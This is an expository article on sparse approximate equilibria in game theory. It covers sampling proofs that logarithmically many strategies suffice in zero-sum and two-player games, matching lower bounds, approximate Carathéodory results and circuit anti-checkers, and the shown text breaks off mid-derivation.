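# Approximate equilibria with few strategies: when a small number of pure strategies or joint actions suffices

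## Games, mixtures and approximate equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's payoff depends on the actions that all the players choose. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. A game with many players has more combinations of actions than any computer could list, and an exact equilibrium may have to spread probability over every one of them. A sparse approximate equilibrium uses only a few actions, or a few combinations of actions, and a player who deviates alone gains at most a small amount. Every finite game has one. For Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that each player needs only a number of actions logarithmic in the number available. How small an equilibrium can be, and whether a small one is easier to find or play, depends on the kind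 of equilibrium and on what is being counted.

### Actions, payoffs and mixed strategies

Let a game have n players, each with m actions, also called pure strategies. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) consists of one action for each player, so there are m^n joint actions, and uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff when the players choose a. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Shifting and rescaling payoffs brings any finite game into this range, where an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range.

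In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree and 0 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the reverse. Whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so no joint action is stable. Stability is possible if the players randomize. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions, and uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff when the players use the mixed strategies σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ). If they randomize independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the distribution over joint actions is called a product distribution.

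A two-player game with m actions per player can be written as two m × m payoff tables, but the size of a full description grows exponentially with the number of players. A hundred players with two actions each have 2^100 joint actions, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a full description lists a hundred payoffs for each. Describing the players' mixed strategies in this game takes only one number per player. Some large games also have short descriptions. *Graphical Games* (Kearns, 2007) surveys one such class, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

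### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium every player's mixed strategy is a best response to the others'. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The condition is

uᵢ(j, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ≤ 0 for every player i and every action j.

Checking single actions j is enough, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions and cannot exceed the highest of them. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof maps each combination of mixed strategies to its set of best responses, then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a combination that lies in its own set of best responses. The proof gives no efficient way to find an equilibrium.

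An ε-Nash equilibrium is a product distribution in which no player can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the only exact equilibrium has both players tossing fair coins. Suppose the matcher instead shows heads with probability 0.6 while the mismatcher still tosses a fair coin. Each player's expected payoff is 0.5. The matcher can't improve on this, but the mismatcher could get 0.6 by always showing tails. This is therefore a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, but not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any smaller ε.

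The definition limits only a player's average loss. A player may still put probability ε on a terrible action, since that lowers the expected payoff by at most ε. The well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is stricter and requires every action a player uses to have an expected payoff within ε of the best response's.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Independence restricts players, and a traffic light shows what they can gain by dropping it. Two drivers meet at a crossing. The payoffs below, with the row driver's first, rescale an example from Roughgarden (2017), *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

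| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 5/6, 5/6 | 5/6, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 5/6 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver independently goes with probability 1/6. Each then has an expected payoff of 5/6, and they crash with probability 1/36. A traffic light that shows green to one driver, chosen uniformly at random, and red to the other gives each an expected payoff of 11/12 with no crashes. Each driver can infer the other's signal, so if the other obeys the light, it is best to go on green and stop on red. The light puts probability 1/2 on each of (Stop, Go) and (Go, Stop), which no product distribution can do.

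Robert Aumann introduced the general concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action a from a publicly known distribution x and tells each player only that player's own part aᵢ, the recommendation. A player may respond with any swap function f, a rule that assigns a replacement action to each recommended action. The distribution x is an ε-correlated equilibrium (ε-CE) if

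E[uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ ε for every player i and every swap function f,

where E is the average over draws of a from x, and a₋ᵢ holds the other players' actions. There are m^m swap functions per player, a number that causes trouble for proofs later on.

A coarse correlated equilibrium allows fewer deviations. Players must decide before they hear the recommendation whether to follow it, and the only alternative is one fixed action. So x is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium (ε-CCE) if

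E[uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ ε for every player i and every action j.

Setting ε to 0 gives the exact versions of both. Every ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-CE, because under independent play a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation. Every ε-CE is an ε-CCE, because "always play j" is a swap function.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) need not be a correlated equilibrium (CE). Let a win pay 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, and suppose the mediator picks one of the three ties uniformly at random. Each player gets 1/2. A player who commits in advance to any one action faces each opposing action with probability 1/3 and also gets 1/2, so this is an exact CCE. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent will also be told "rock", and can win by switching to paper. Switching to the winning action after every recommendation gains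 1/2. When each player has only two actions, exact CE and exact CCE coincide, and an ε-CCE is always a 2ε-CE, because a swap function that changes both recommendations gains the sum of what the two fixed actions gain.

Some authors instead define ε-CE by requiring that no player gain more than ε by changing a single recommendation, weighted by how often it occurs. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, point out that this condition is nearly vacuous when m is large. In any game with at least 1/ε actions per player, the mediator can pick a number j uniformly at random from a list of k ≥ 1/ε and tell every player to play action j. Each recommendation then occurs with probability 1/k, so changing one gains at most 1/k ≤ ε, whatever the payoffs are. This argument does not apply to the definition with swap functions, which adds up the gains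 over all recommendations.

### An exact equilibrium that needs every action

Rock-paper-scissors can be generalized to any odd number of actions m, with each action beating half of the others. One way is to arrange the actions in a circle and have each beat the next (m − 1)/2 clockwise. A player who picks uniformly among all m actions has an expected payoff of 1/2 against every opposing action, because wins and losses balance and the remaining case is a tie. Uniform play by both players is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

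Uniform play is also the only equilibrium strategy, by an argument in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024). The payoffs sum to 1 and either player can secure 1/2, so any equilibrium strategy p must earn at least 1/2 against every action. If p earned more than 1/2 against some action, it would also average more than 1/2 against a uniform opponent, who plays every action with positive probability. But every strategy earns exactly 1/2 against uniform play, so p must earn exactly 1/2 against each of the m actions. This gives m linear equations for its m probabilities. When the payoffs are doubled, the matrix of these equations has 1 in each diagonal entry and 0 or 2 in every other entry. Every term of its determinant is then even except the product of the diagonal entries, which is 1. The determinant is therefore odd, and so nonzero, which means the equations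 have a single solution.

*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) recounts that Fisher and Ryan had already proved uniqueness in 1992 for all games of this win-or-lose type. It also mentions that in random games, as the number of actions grows, an optimal strategy uses about half of them on average. So large supports are common, although full supports require some deliberate construction.

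Allowing correlation does not reduce the number of joint actions needed for an exact equilibrium of this game. By a theorem of Forges, used in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2009), a two-player zero-sum game with a unique Nash equilibrium has no other correlated equilibrium. The same holds for constant-sum games such as this one, so all m² joint actions have positive probability. In games that are not constant-sum, correlation can reduce the number of joint actions and raise payoffs. Viossat describes a 3 × 3 game by Moulin and Vial whose unique Nash equilibrium is again uniform and gives each player 1/2 on a 0-to-1 scale. That game also has a correlated equilibrium that mixes evenly over the six joint actions off the diagonal and gives each player 3/4, because it avoids the diagonal, where both players get 0.

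An approximate equilibrium can need far fewer actions than an exact one. In the circular game with 1,005 actions, suppose both players mix evenly over five equally spaced actions. Any half of the circle contains two or three of the five, so a deviating player beats at most three and expects at most 3/5, a gain of at most 0.1. Five actions therefore suffice for a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, while an exact equilibrium needs all 1,005. The circular game is unusually favorable because the same five-point construction works however many actions there are. In less regular games, the number needed can grow with m.

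### Three measures of size

"Small" can refer to at least three quantities, and results about one often imply little about the others. The support per player is the number of actions a player uses with positive probability. It matters to whoever has to carry out the strategy. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), for example, study players with limited randomness, who can play only sparse mixed strategies. The joint support is the number of joint actions with positive probability, that is, the number a mediator has to choose among. The description length is the number of symbols needed to write down the distribution.

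The joint support can be large even when each player uses few actions and the equilibrium has a short description. For example, if 100 players form 50 separate pairs and each pair plays matching pennies, then in the only Nash equilibrium everybody tosses a fair coin, and the distribution is uniform over all 2^100 joint actions. Every ε-equilibrium also has all 2^100 joint actions in its support when ε is below 1/3. If one member of a pair plays a fixed action, then one of the two can gain at least 1/3 by deviating, so all 100 players must mix, and each player who mixes doubles the size of the joint support.

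A mediator can do far better by drawing one of the four outcomes of a single game of matching pennies uniformly at random and having all 50 pairs play it. A player who is told "heads" still considers the partner equally likely to show heads or tails, and no other player affects the payoff. The resulting distribution is therefore an exact correlated equilibrium with four joint actions.

| Distribution | Support per player | Joint support | Description |
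|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent fair coins | 2 | 2^100 | one line |
| One random outcome, copied to all 50 pairs | 2 | 4 | one line |
| Uniform play by both players, 1,005-action rock-paper-scissors | 1,005 | 1,010,025 | one line |
| One fixed joint action of 100 players, two actions each, with no pattern | 1 | 1 | 100 bits |

A strategy with small support may still lack a short description, since even a strategy over two actions may use a probability with infinitely many digits. Roughgarden notes that every two-player game with integer payoffs has a Nash equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers of reasonable length, but he lists this among the ways in which two-player games are nicer than games with three or more players.

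### Uniform lists and random samples

A distribution is k-uniform if it is uniform over a list of k items, repetitions allowed. Its support has at most k items, and every probability is a multiple of 1/k, which limits the number of digits needed to write it down. For a player with two actions, the k-uniform strategies are those with probabilities c/k and 1 − c/k for a whole number c. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013) uses strategies of this form. The traffic light is 2-uniform over joint actions, and the drivers' mixed equilibrium is 6-uniform for each driver.

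The items on the list may be one player's actions or whole joint actions. If each of n players independently uses a k-uniform strategy, the joint support can contain as many as k^n joint actions, while a k-uniform distribution over joint actions has at most k in its support.

A list of k actions, each chosen from m, takes about k log₂ m bits to write down, and there are at most m^k such lists. Babichenko and Peretz (2013), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling*, observe that if a k-uniform approximate equilibrium exists for a small k, an algorithm can find one by exhaustive search over combinations of lists.

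To show that a short list exists, the standard method draws one at random from an exact equilibrium and bounds the chance that it fails. The method rests on two facts about probability. The first is Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, X_k be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let μ be the expected value of their average. For every t > 0,

P(average − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2kt²).

This is the formula for sums in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, rewritten for an average. The same bound holds for averages below the expected value. Gains from deviating lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so their bound weakens to e^(−kt²/2).

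By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. Allowing dependence is essential here because a single random list has to pass many tests at once, and all the tests depend on the same draws.

Suppose that 10,000 different averages, each of numbers between 0 and 1, depend on the same k = 500 draws, and that an average fails if it exceeds its expected value by 0.1 or more. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that any given average fails by e^(−10), about 0.000045. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 fails is at most about 0.45. Because this is below 1, there must be some list of 500 draws for which no average fails. The same argument works with 461 draws. For a million averages, 691 draws are enough, so 100 times as many averages require only about 50%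 more draws.

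## Two-player zero-sum games: why logarithmically many strategies suffice

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. We can rescale the payoffs so that the first player gets u(i, j), a number between 0 and 1, when the players choose actions i and j, and the second gets 1 − u(i, j). The payoffs then sum to 1 rather than 0, but the players' incentives are the same. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value v. The first player has a mixed strategy that secures an expected payoff of at least v against every opposing action, and the second has one that holds the first player's expected payoff to at most v. These strategies are optimal, and a strategy is ε-optimal if its guarantee is within ε of the optimal one.

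If both players use ε-optimal strategies, the first player's expected payoff lies between v − ε and v + ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Two sparse ε-optimal strategies therefore form a sparse 2ε-Nash equilibrium, and the players can search for their strategies independently.

### The sampling proof

If the opponent has m actions, a player has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy for every whole number k greater than ln(m)/(2ε²). Althöfer (*On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, 1994) and Lipton and Young (*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, 1994) found this central theorem independently. Lipton and Young's proof uses only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

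Take the first player's side. Draw k actions i₁, …, i_k independently from an optimal strategy, and fix one opposing action j. The payoffs u(i₁, j), …, u(i_k, j) are independent numbers between 0 and 1. Each has an expected value of at least v, because the strategy is optimal. By Hoeffding's inequality,

P(average of u(i₁, j), …, u(i_k, j) ≤ v − ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The list fails if this happens for at least one of the m opposing actions. By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most m·e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 when k > ln(m)/(2ε²). So some list of k actions does not fail, and a player who mixes uniformly over it secures more than v − ε.

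Only the opponent's number of actions matters in the proof, not the player's own, because each opponent action is one more test the player's mixed strategy must pass. The table gives the smallest k that the formula allows.

| Opponent's actions | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 346 | 1,382 | 34,539 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 2,764 | 69,078 |
| 2^100 | 3,466 | 13,863 | 346,574 |

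Increasing the number of opposing actions from a million to 2^100 multiplies k by five, and halving ε multiplies it by four, so k is far more sensitive to accuracy than to the number of actions. The theorem doesn't help in small games, because a player always has an exactly optimal strategy that uses at most m actions, where m is the number of actions the opponent has. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives a value below m only once m reaches about 1,460.

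The proof shows that a good list exists, and a few extra draws make a random list good with high probability. If the opponent has a million actions and ε = 0.05, a list of 3,685 draws from an optimal strategy fails with probability at most 1%. Anyone can check a list by computing its average payoff against each opposing action.

A checked list is also a short proof of a bound on the game's value v. A good list for the first player gives a lower bound, and a good list for the second gives an upper bound. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) uses lists in this way for games so large that writing out a single mixed strategy in full would take exponentially many variables.

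### Games that force a player to use many actions

The theorem also implies that if k actions are not enough for an ε-optimal strategy, the opponent must have at least e^(2kε²) actions. For k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 485 million. The opponent needs this many because every short list of the player's actions must have its own opposing action that does well against the whole list.

Althöfer found a game with this property, which *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy* (2015) describes as hide-and-seek. The hider picks one of ℓ locations, where ℓ is even, and the seeker searches half of them. The hider gets 1 if the seeker misses and 0 otherwise. If either player chooses uniformly at random, the hider's expected payoff is 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2.

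A hider who uses at most half of the locations gets nothing, because the seeker can search them all. Suppose the hider uses s locations, more than half. The seeker searches the ℓ/2 likeliest ones, which carry at least a share ℓ/(2s) of the probability, so the hider's expected payoff is at most 1 − ℓ/(2s). To secure 1/2 − ε the hider therefore needs

s ≥ ℓ/(1 + 2ε).

With 100 locations and ε = 0.1, the hider must use at least 84 of them. In general, with ℓ locations, the seeker has m = C(ℓ, ℓ/2) actions, one for each way to choose half of them. Since m is less than 2^ℓ, ℓ exceeds log₂ m, and the hider's support must be of order log m. Babichenko and colleagues credit this lower bound to Althöfer.

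The hider must also spread probability almost evenly. A calculation in Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), converted here to payoffs between 0 and 1, shows that if a hider secures 1/2 − ε, the probability of every set of locations is within 2ε of its probability under the uniform distribution. The circular version of rock-paper-scissors does not require such an even spread, since five equally spaced actions did nearly as well there as all 1,005.

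In Althöfer's game, only the hider does worse when limited to a few pure strategies. The seeker has an exactly optimal strategy that uses two actions, by picking any half of the locations and tossing a fair coin to decide whether to search that half or the other. Each location is then searched with probability 1/2.

Althöfer's game shows that the logarithm is necessary, but its lower bound has no factor of 1/ε². Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, used random games to obtain a lower bound with both factors. In these games, a coin toss decides whether each payoff is 0 or 1. If both players have many actions, the value is close to 1/2, because either player can nearly guarantee 1/2 by playing uniformly. Klein and Young then restrict the player who wants low payoffs to a fixed set of s actions.

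1. Against these s actions, each opposing action has an average payoff near 1/2, with random fluctuations. The chance that the average exceeds 1/2 by some fixed multiple of ε is at least e^(−csε²) for a constant c, because Hoeffding's bound is close to the truth for coin tosses.
2. If s is below a small multiple of log(m)/ε², many of the opponent's m actions get this lucky.
3. The opponent mixes uniformly over the lucky actions. Each of the s actions now costs noticeably more than the value of the game, so no choice of weights on them can help.
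4. For any one set of s actions, this argument fails with a probability so small that the union bound covers all sets of s actions at once.

The third step is needed because the restricted player may weight the s actions unevenly, and a reply that happens to do well against the even mixture might do badly against an uneven one. The result is that near-optimal strategies need a support of order log(m)/ε², provided this is below roughly the square root of m and the player has at least that many actions. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, later used random games with payoffs of this kind to find the smallest joint support of approximate correlated equilibria.

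The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ greatly. Klein and Young state their lower bound for relative errors. Converted to absolute errors, their explicit bound is always below ln(m)/(4000ε²), less than 1/2,000 of the upper bound. For a million actions at ε = 0.05, the lower bound is less than two actions and the upper bound is 2,764. So "tight" here means only that no general theorem can beat the order log(m)/ε². How far below 2,764 the true number might be in this example remains open.

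### Few points in a convex hull

The theorem also has a geometric form. The payoffs of one action against the opponent's m actions define a point in m-dimensional space. Each mixed strategy corresponds to a weighted average of these points, and the set of all such averages is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.

Carathéodory's theorem states that any point in the convex hull of a set in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. For example, any point inside a polygon is a weighted average of at most three corners. A mixed strategy corresponds to a point in m-dimensional space whose coordinates are its expected payoffs against each of the opponent's m actions, so some mix of at most m + 1 actions gives exactly the same payoffs. For an optimal strategy, m actions are enough. Its point must lie on the boundary of the hull, because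 from an interior point the player could raise all m payoffs at once, and every boundary point lies in a face of dimension at most m − 1.

In approximate versions of the theorem, the number of points needed can be independent of the dimension. The proof is short for ordinary Euclidean distance. Let all the points lie within distance 1 of the origin, and let z be a weighted average of them. Draw k of the points independently, using the weights as probabilities. The errors of different draws are independent and average to zero, so the expected squared distance between z and the average of the draws is at most 1/k. Hence some list of k points has an average within 1/√k of z. For example, 100 points give an error of at most 0.1 in any dimension.

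In a game, though, the player cares about the largest error over all m coordinates, rather than the Euclidean distance, because the opponent will pick the worst coordinate. *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2015) covers both measures by using the ℓp norm, (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is Euclidean length at p = 2 and approaches the largest coordinate in absolute value as p grows. For points in the unit ball of this norm, about 4p/ε² of them suffice, and the order p/ε² is the best possible for a bound that ignores the dimension. At p = ln m, the norm is within a factor e of the largest coordinate, and p/ε² becomes ln(m)/ε², so the logarithm comes from requiring accuracy against every opposing action at once.

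The geometric theorem approximates any mixed strategy, optimal or not, and bounds the error in both directions. The sampling proof needs only 2m tests instead of m, so any k above ln(2m)/(2ε²) suffices. For a million actions and ε = 0.05, this means k = 2,902 instead of 2,764. General two-player games need this stronger form because each player's list must also preserve the other player's incentives.

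Mathematicians found these results several times. Mirrokni and colleagues trace the Euclidean case to Novikoff's 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, and the general case to a lemma of Maurey in functional analysis.

Choosing the points by independent sampling gives an error of order √(log(m)/k). Reis and Rothvoss (2022), in *Approximate Carathéodory bounds via Discrepancy Theory*, reduced this to order √(log(2m/k)/k). Their method rounds the exact weights step by step, using a random walk that keeps all the coordinate errors small at once. The improvement matters when k is close to m, where the logarithm shrinks to a constant. It is consistent with Klein and Young's lower bound, which applies only while k is below about √m. In that range log(2m/k) is more than half of log m, so the two expressions have the same order.

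### Building the list without sampling

Sampling from an optimal strategy requires finding one first, which may be the hard part in a large game. A greedy procedure avoids this by building a list of actions one at a time, giving the most weight to the opposing actions against which the list has done worst so far.

For each opposing action j, let Uⱼ be the total payoff against j of the actions chosen so far, and give j the weight e^(−4εUⱼ). At the start, every Uⱼ is 0, so the weights sum to m. In each round, the player adds the action that minimizes the new sum of weights.

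To see why this works, compare the greedy choice with a random draw from an optimal strategy. Against any j, the draw earns a random payoff X between 0 and 1 with an expected value of at least v. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives

E[e^(−4εX)] ≤ e^(−4εv + 2ε²).

So a random draw would multiply the sum of weights by at most e^(−4εv + 2ε²) on average, and the greedy choice multiplies it by no more than that average. After k rounds the sum is at most m·e^(−4εkv + 2kε²). If the list had failed against some j, then Uⱼ would be at most k(v − ε), and the weight of j would be at least e^(−4εkv + 4kε²). For k > ln(m)/(2ε²), this weight would exceed the whole sum, which is impossible.

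The greedy list is therefore the same length as the one in the sampling proof. The analysis uses the optimal strategy, but the player doesn't need to know it or v. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if the procedure begins with rock, it picks paper or scissors in the second round and the remaining action in the third. All three totals then equal 3/2, and the list is an exact optimal strategy.

This way of turning a proof by random choice into an algorithm is called the method of conditional probabilities. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* uses it to derive a similar procedure with relative error for a player who wants to keep payoffs low. The procedure takes 2 ln(m)/(με²) rounds, where μ is the value of the game, and this number can be very large when μ is small. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the two-sided version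 of Althöfer's theorem. Players in many-player games can use similar procedures with weights to learn from repeated play.

The geometric versions of the theorem also have algorithms that add one point at a time. Mirrokni and colleagues use mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. Combettes and Pokutta (2019), in *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, get the same bounds with a simpler method. It starts from any corner of the convex set, then repeatedly finds the corner furthest in the direction of steepest improvement and moves part of the way towards it. A variant that recomputes the best weights for all the chosen corners after each step takes longer per step, but in their experiments it reached the same accuracy with far fewer corners.

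Klein and Young's lower bound also limits how fast such algorithms can be. If an algorithm learns about a player's strategies only through queries for a best response to a mixture of the opponent's strategies, each answer can be a single action, so the support grows by at most one per query. In Klein and Young's random games, the algorithm therefore needs on the order of log(m)/ε² queries. Some newer methods need a number of steps that grows only like 1/ε, but each step solves a harder problem than finding a best response.

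### Small sets of hard inputs

Lipton and Young wanted the theorem for games too large to write down. In their main application, one player picks a circuit and the other picks an input. A circuit is a network of logic gates that reads b bits and outputs yes or no. Its size s is the number of bits in its description, so there are at most 2^s circuits of size s. Fix a yes-or-no question about strings of b bits, and let C be the size of the smallest circuit that gives the correct answer on all 2^b strings.

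Every circuit smaller than C errs on some string, but different circuits may err on different strings, so it is not obvious that a short list can include an error for every circuit. Lipton and Young call such a list an anti-checker. They proved that if b is large enough and s ≤ Cε²/(3b), there is a list of s/ε² strings on which every circuit of size s is wrong on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of the strings. No list can guarantee a fraction above 1/2, because either the circuit that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right on at least half of the list.

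The proof applies the sparse-strategy theorem twice to one game, once for each player. One player picks a circuit of size s and the other picks a string. The string player gets 1 if the circuit errs on the string and 0 otherwise. Let the game's value be 1/2 − δ. δ is not negative, because the circuit player can choose "always yes" or "always no" with equal probability.

**The value is close to 1/2.** Suppose δ is positive. The circuit player faces 2^b opposing actions, so with a tolerance of δ the theorem gives a list of about b·ln(2)/(2δ²) circuits such that, on every string, fewer than half of them err. A larger circuit that runs them all and takes a majority vote is correct on every string, so its size, roughly s·b·ln(2)/(2δ²), must be at least C. Since C is at least 3bs/ε², δ² is at most about ε²·ln(2)/6, so δ is at most about 0.34ε.

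**A short list of strings nearly achieves it.** The string player's opponent has at most 2^s actions. With a tolerance of ε − δ, the theorem therefore gives a list of about s·ln(2)/(2(ε − δ)²) strings on which every circuit errs at least a fraction (1/2 − δ) − (ε − δ) = 1/2 − ε of the time. Because δ is at most about 0.34ε, the list has about 0.8·s/ε² strings, which is within the claimed bound of s/ε².

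With ε = 1/3, the condition becomes C ≥ 27bs, the list has 9s strings, and every circuit of size s errs on at least a sixth of them. Suppose b = 1,000 is large enough for the theorem, and the smallest correct circuit for some question takes 27 million bits to describe. Then there are 9,000 strings, out of 2^1000, on which every circuit of 1,000 bits makes at least 1,500 mistakes.

A shorter list suffices if each circuit only has to err on one string in it. At ε = 1/3, any given circuit errs on a string drawn from the string player's optimal strategy with probability at least about 0.39. The chance that it errs on none of k independent strings is therefore at most about 0.61^k, so by the union bound over 2^s circuits, about 1.4s strings suffice instead of 9s.

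The assumption that C exceeds s by a factor of order b is close to necessary. A circuit of size proportional to bs can store all 9s strings with their answers, so no list of this length can defeat circuits much larger than that. A circuit that stores an anti-checker and outputs one of its strings at random is a generator of hard instances that defeats every circuit smaller than itself by a factor of order b/ε².

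These are existence results. The greedy procedure could in principle construct an anti-checker, but in each round it would have to compare 2^b strings against up to 2^s circuits.

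## Nash equilibria of two-player games

In a zero-sum game, each player can look for a sparse strategy separately, because a strategy that secures the value of the game does so whatever the opponent plays. Most games have no such value. Roughgarden gives the example of two friends, Alice and Bob, who choose a restaurant separately. On a 0-to-1 scale, Alice gets 1 and Bob 1/2 if both go to the Italian restaurant, the payoffs are reversed if both go to the Thai one, and both get 0 if they eat alone. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favorite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 1/3. Strategies taken from different equilibria also need not form an equilibrium. If Alice plays her part of the Italian equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the Thai one, both get 0.

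A sparse approximation must therefore start from one particular equilibrium, and each player's list of actions must preserve the other player's incentives. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is possible for every Nash equilibrium of every two-player game. Let (σ₁, σ₂) be a Nash equilibrium with payoffs v₁ and v₂, and let each player have m actions. For every ε > 0 and every integer k ≥ 12 ln(m)/ε², some pair of k-uniform strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium and gives each player i a payoff within ε of vᵢ.

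### Sampled actions are already best replies

The shortest proof follows Roughgarden's sketch. Draw k actions independently from σ₁ and k from σ₂, and let each player mix uniformly over their own list. Now fix any action i of player 1. Its expected payoff against player 2's list is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is u₁(i, σ₂). By Hoeffding's inequality in both directions, the chance that the average is off by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2m actions between them, so by the union bound the chance that at least one payoff is off by this much is at most

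4m·e^(−kε²/2),

which is below 1 when k > 2 ln(4m)/ε². Some pair of lists therefore gets all 2m payoffs right to within ε/2.

Every action on player 1's list has positive probability in σ₁. Players use only best replies in an exact equilibrium, so each listed action earns exactly v₁ against σ₂, and no other action earns more. Against player 2's list, each listed action earns more than v₁ − ε/2, and every action earns less than v₁ + ε/2. Player 1 can therefore gain less than ε by deviating. The same holds for player 2, and both players' payoffs are within ε/2 of their original values. The condition k ≥ 12 ln(m)/ε² is more than enough for these bounds whenever m is at least 2.

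The step from σ₂ to player 2's list is ordinary sampling. Player 1's own draws add no error to player 1's payoff, because in equilibrium every action player 1 might draw is equally good. A list drawn from some other mixed strategy could contain too many of its worse actions. The proof also gives a stronger result than the theorem states, since every action on the lists is within ε of a best reply and the equilibrium is therefore well-supported. Lipton and colleagues instead estimate the payoff of one list against the other in two steps, each with a tolerance of ε/4, which leads to the larger constant. Their union bound, as printed, works only for games with at least 66 actions, but the best-reply argument also covers smaller games.

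The lists preserve payoffs but do not closely match the original probabilities. If an equilibrium is uniform over a million actions, a list of 3,041 omits at least 99.6% of them. Lipton and colleagues note that a strategy close to the original in total probability would also give an approximate equilibrium, but that no sparse strategy is this close to a uniform one.

At ε = 0.1, the two conditions give these list lengths:

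| Actions per player | k ≥ 12 ln(m)/ε² | k > 2 ln(4m)/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,290 | 1,659 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,579 | 3,041 |
| 2^100 | 83,178 | 14,141 |

As in zero-sum games, the theorem helps only when k is less than m. At ε = 0.1, the original bound is less than m only when there are more than about 11,200 actions, and the sharper bound only when there are more than about 1,775.

Dropping the zero-sum assumption adds surprisingly few draws. For a 0.1-Nash equilibrium of a game with a million actions, 2,764 draws per player are enough if the game is zero-sum, and 3,041 are enough in general.

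### Three actions reach 1/2

If players tolerate a gain of 1/2, the number of actions doesn't depend on m at all. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, need only three actions in total:

1. Take any action i of player 1.
2. Let j be a best reply of player 2 to i.
3. Let i′ be a best reply of player 1 to j.

Player 2 always plays j, and player 1 plays i or i′ with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 could do better only when playing i, because i′ is a best reply to j. Player 2 could do better only when player 1 plays i′, because j is a best reply to i. Each case occurs half the time, so neither player can gain more than 1/2 on average by switching strategies.

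In matching pennies, the construction can have an error of exactly 1/2. If the matcher starts with heads, the mismatcher replies with tails, and the matcher's best reply is tails. The matcher then plays heads and tails with equal probability against an opponent who always plays tails, and could gain 1/2 by always playing tails too. In larger games, the starting action i may be very bad, because the construction lets player 1 choose any action.

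A constant number of actions gives much better accuracy if the players only want the payoffs of an equilibrium. Lipton and colleagues show that for any pair of mixed strategies, in equilibrium or not, and any k ≥ 5/ε², some pair of k-uniform strategies gives both players payoffs within ε of the original ones. The logarithm disappears because the lists have to preserve only two payoffs instead of 2m. At ε = 0.1, 500 actions per player are enough in a game of any size. But a player may gain a great deal by deviating from these strategies. Lipton and colleagues imagine a treaty under which both players stick to their lists and each watches for an action that isn't on the other's list.

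*Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, 2007) used such lists to get an approximation error below 1/2. Its algorithm guesses the payoffs v₁ and v₂ of an exact equilibrium and a pair of short lists that nearly achieve them. It then solves a system of linear inequalities to find a second pair of strategies, which may use any number of actions. Against these strategies, no action may earn noticeably more than v₁ or v₂. The strategies must also earn about v₁ and v₂ against the lists, and the lists must earn as much against them. Each player follows the list with probability δ and the second strategy otherwise.

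Leave out the small errors and consider player 1. At least one of the two players follows a list with probability 1 − (1 − δ)², so player 1 earns at least v₁(1 − (1 − δ)²). A deviation earns at most 1 when player 2 follows the list and at most v₁ otherwise, so player 1's gain from deviating is at most

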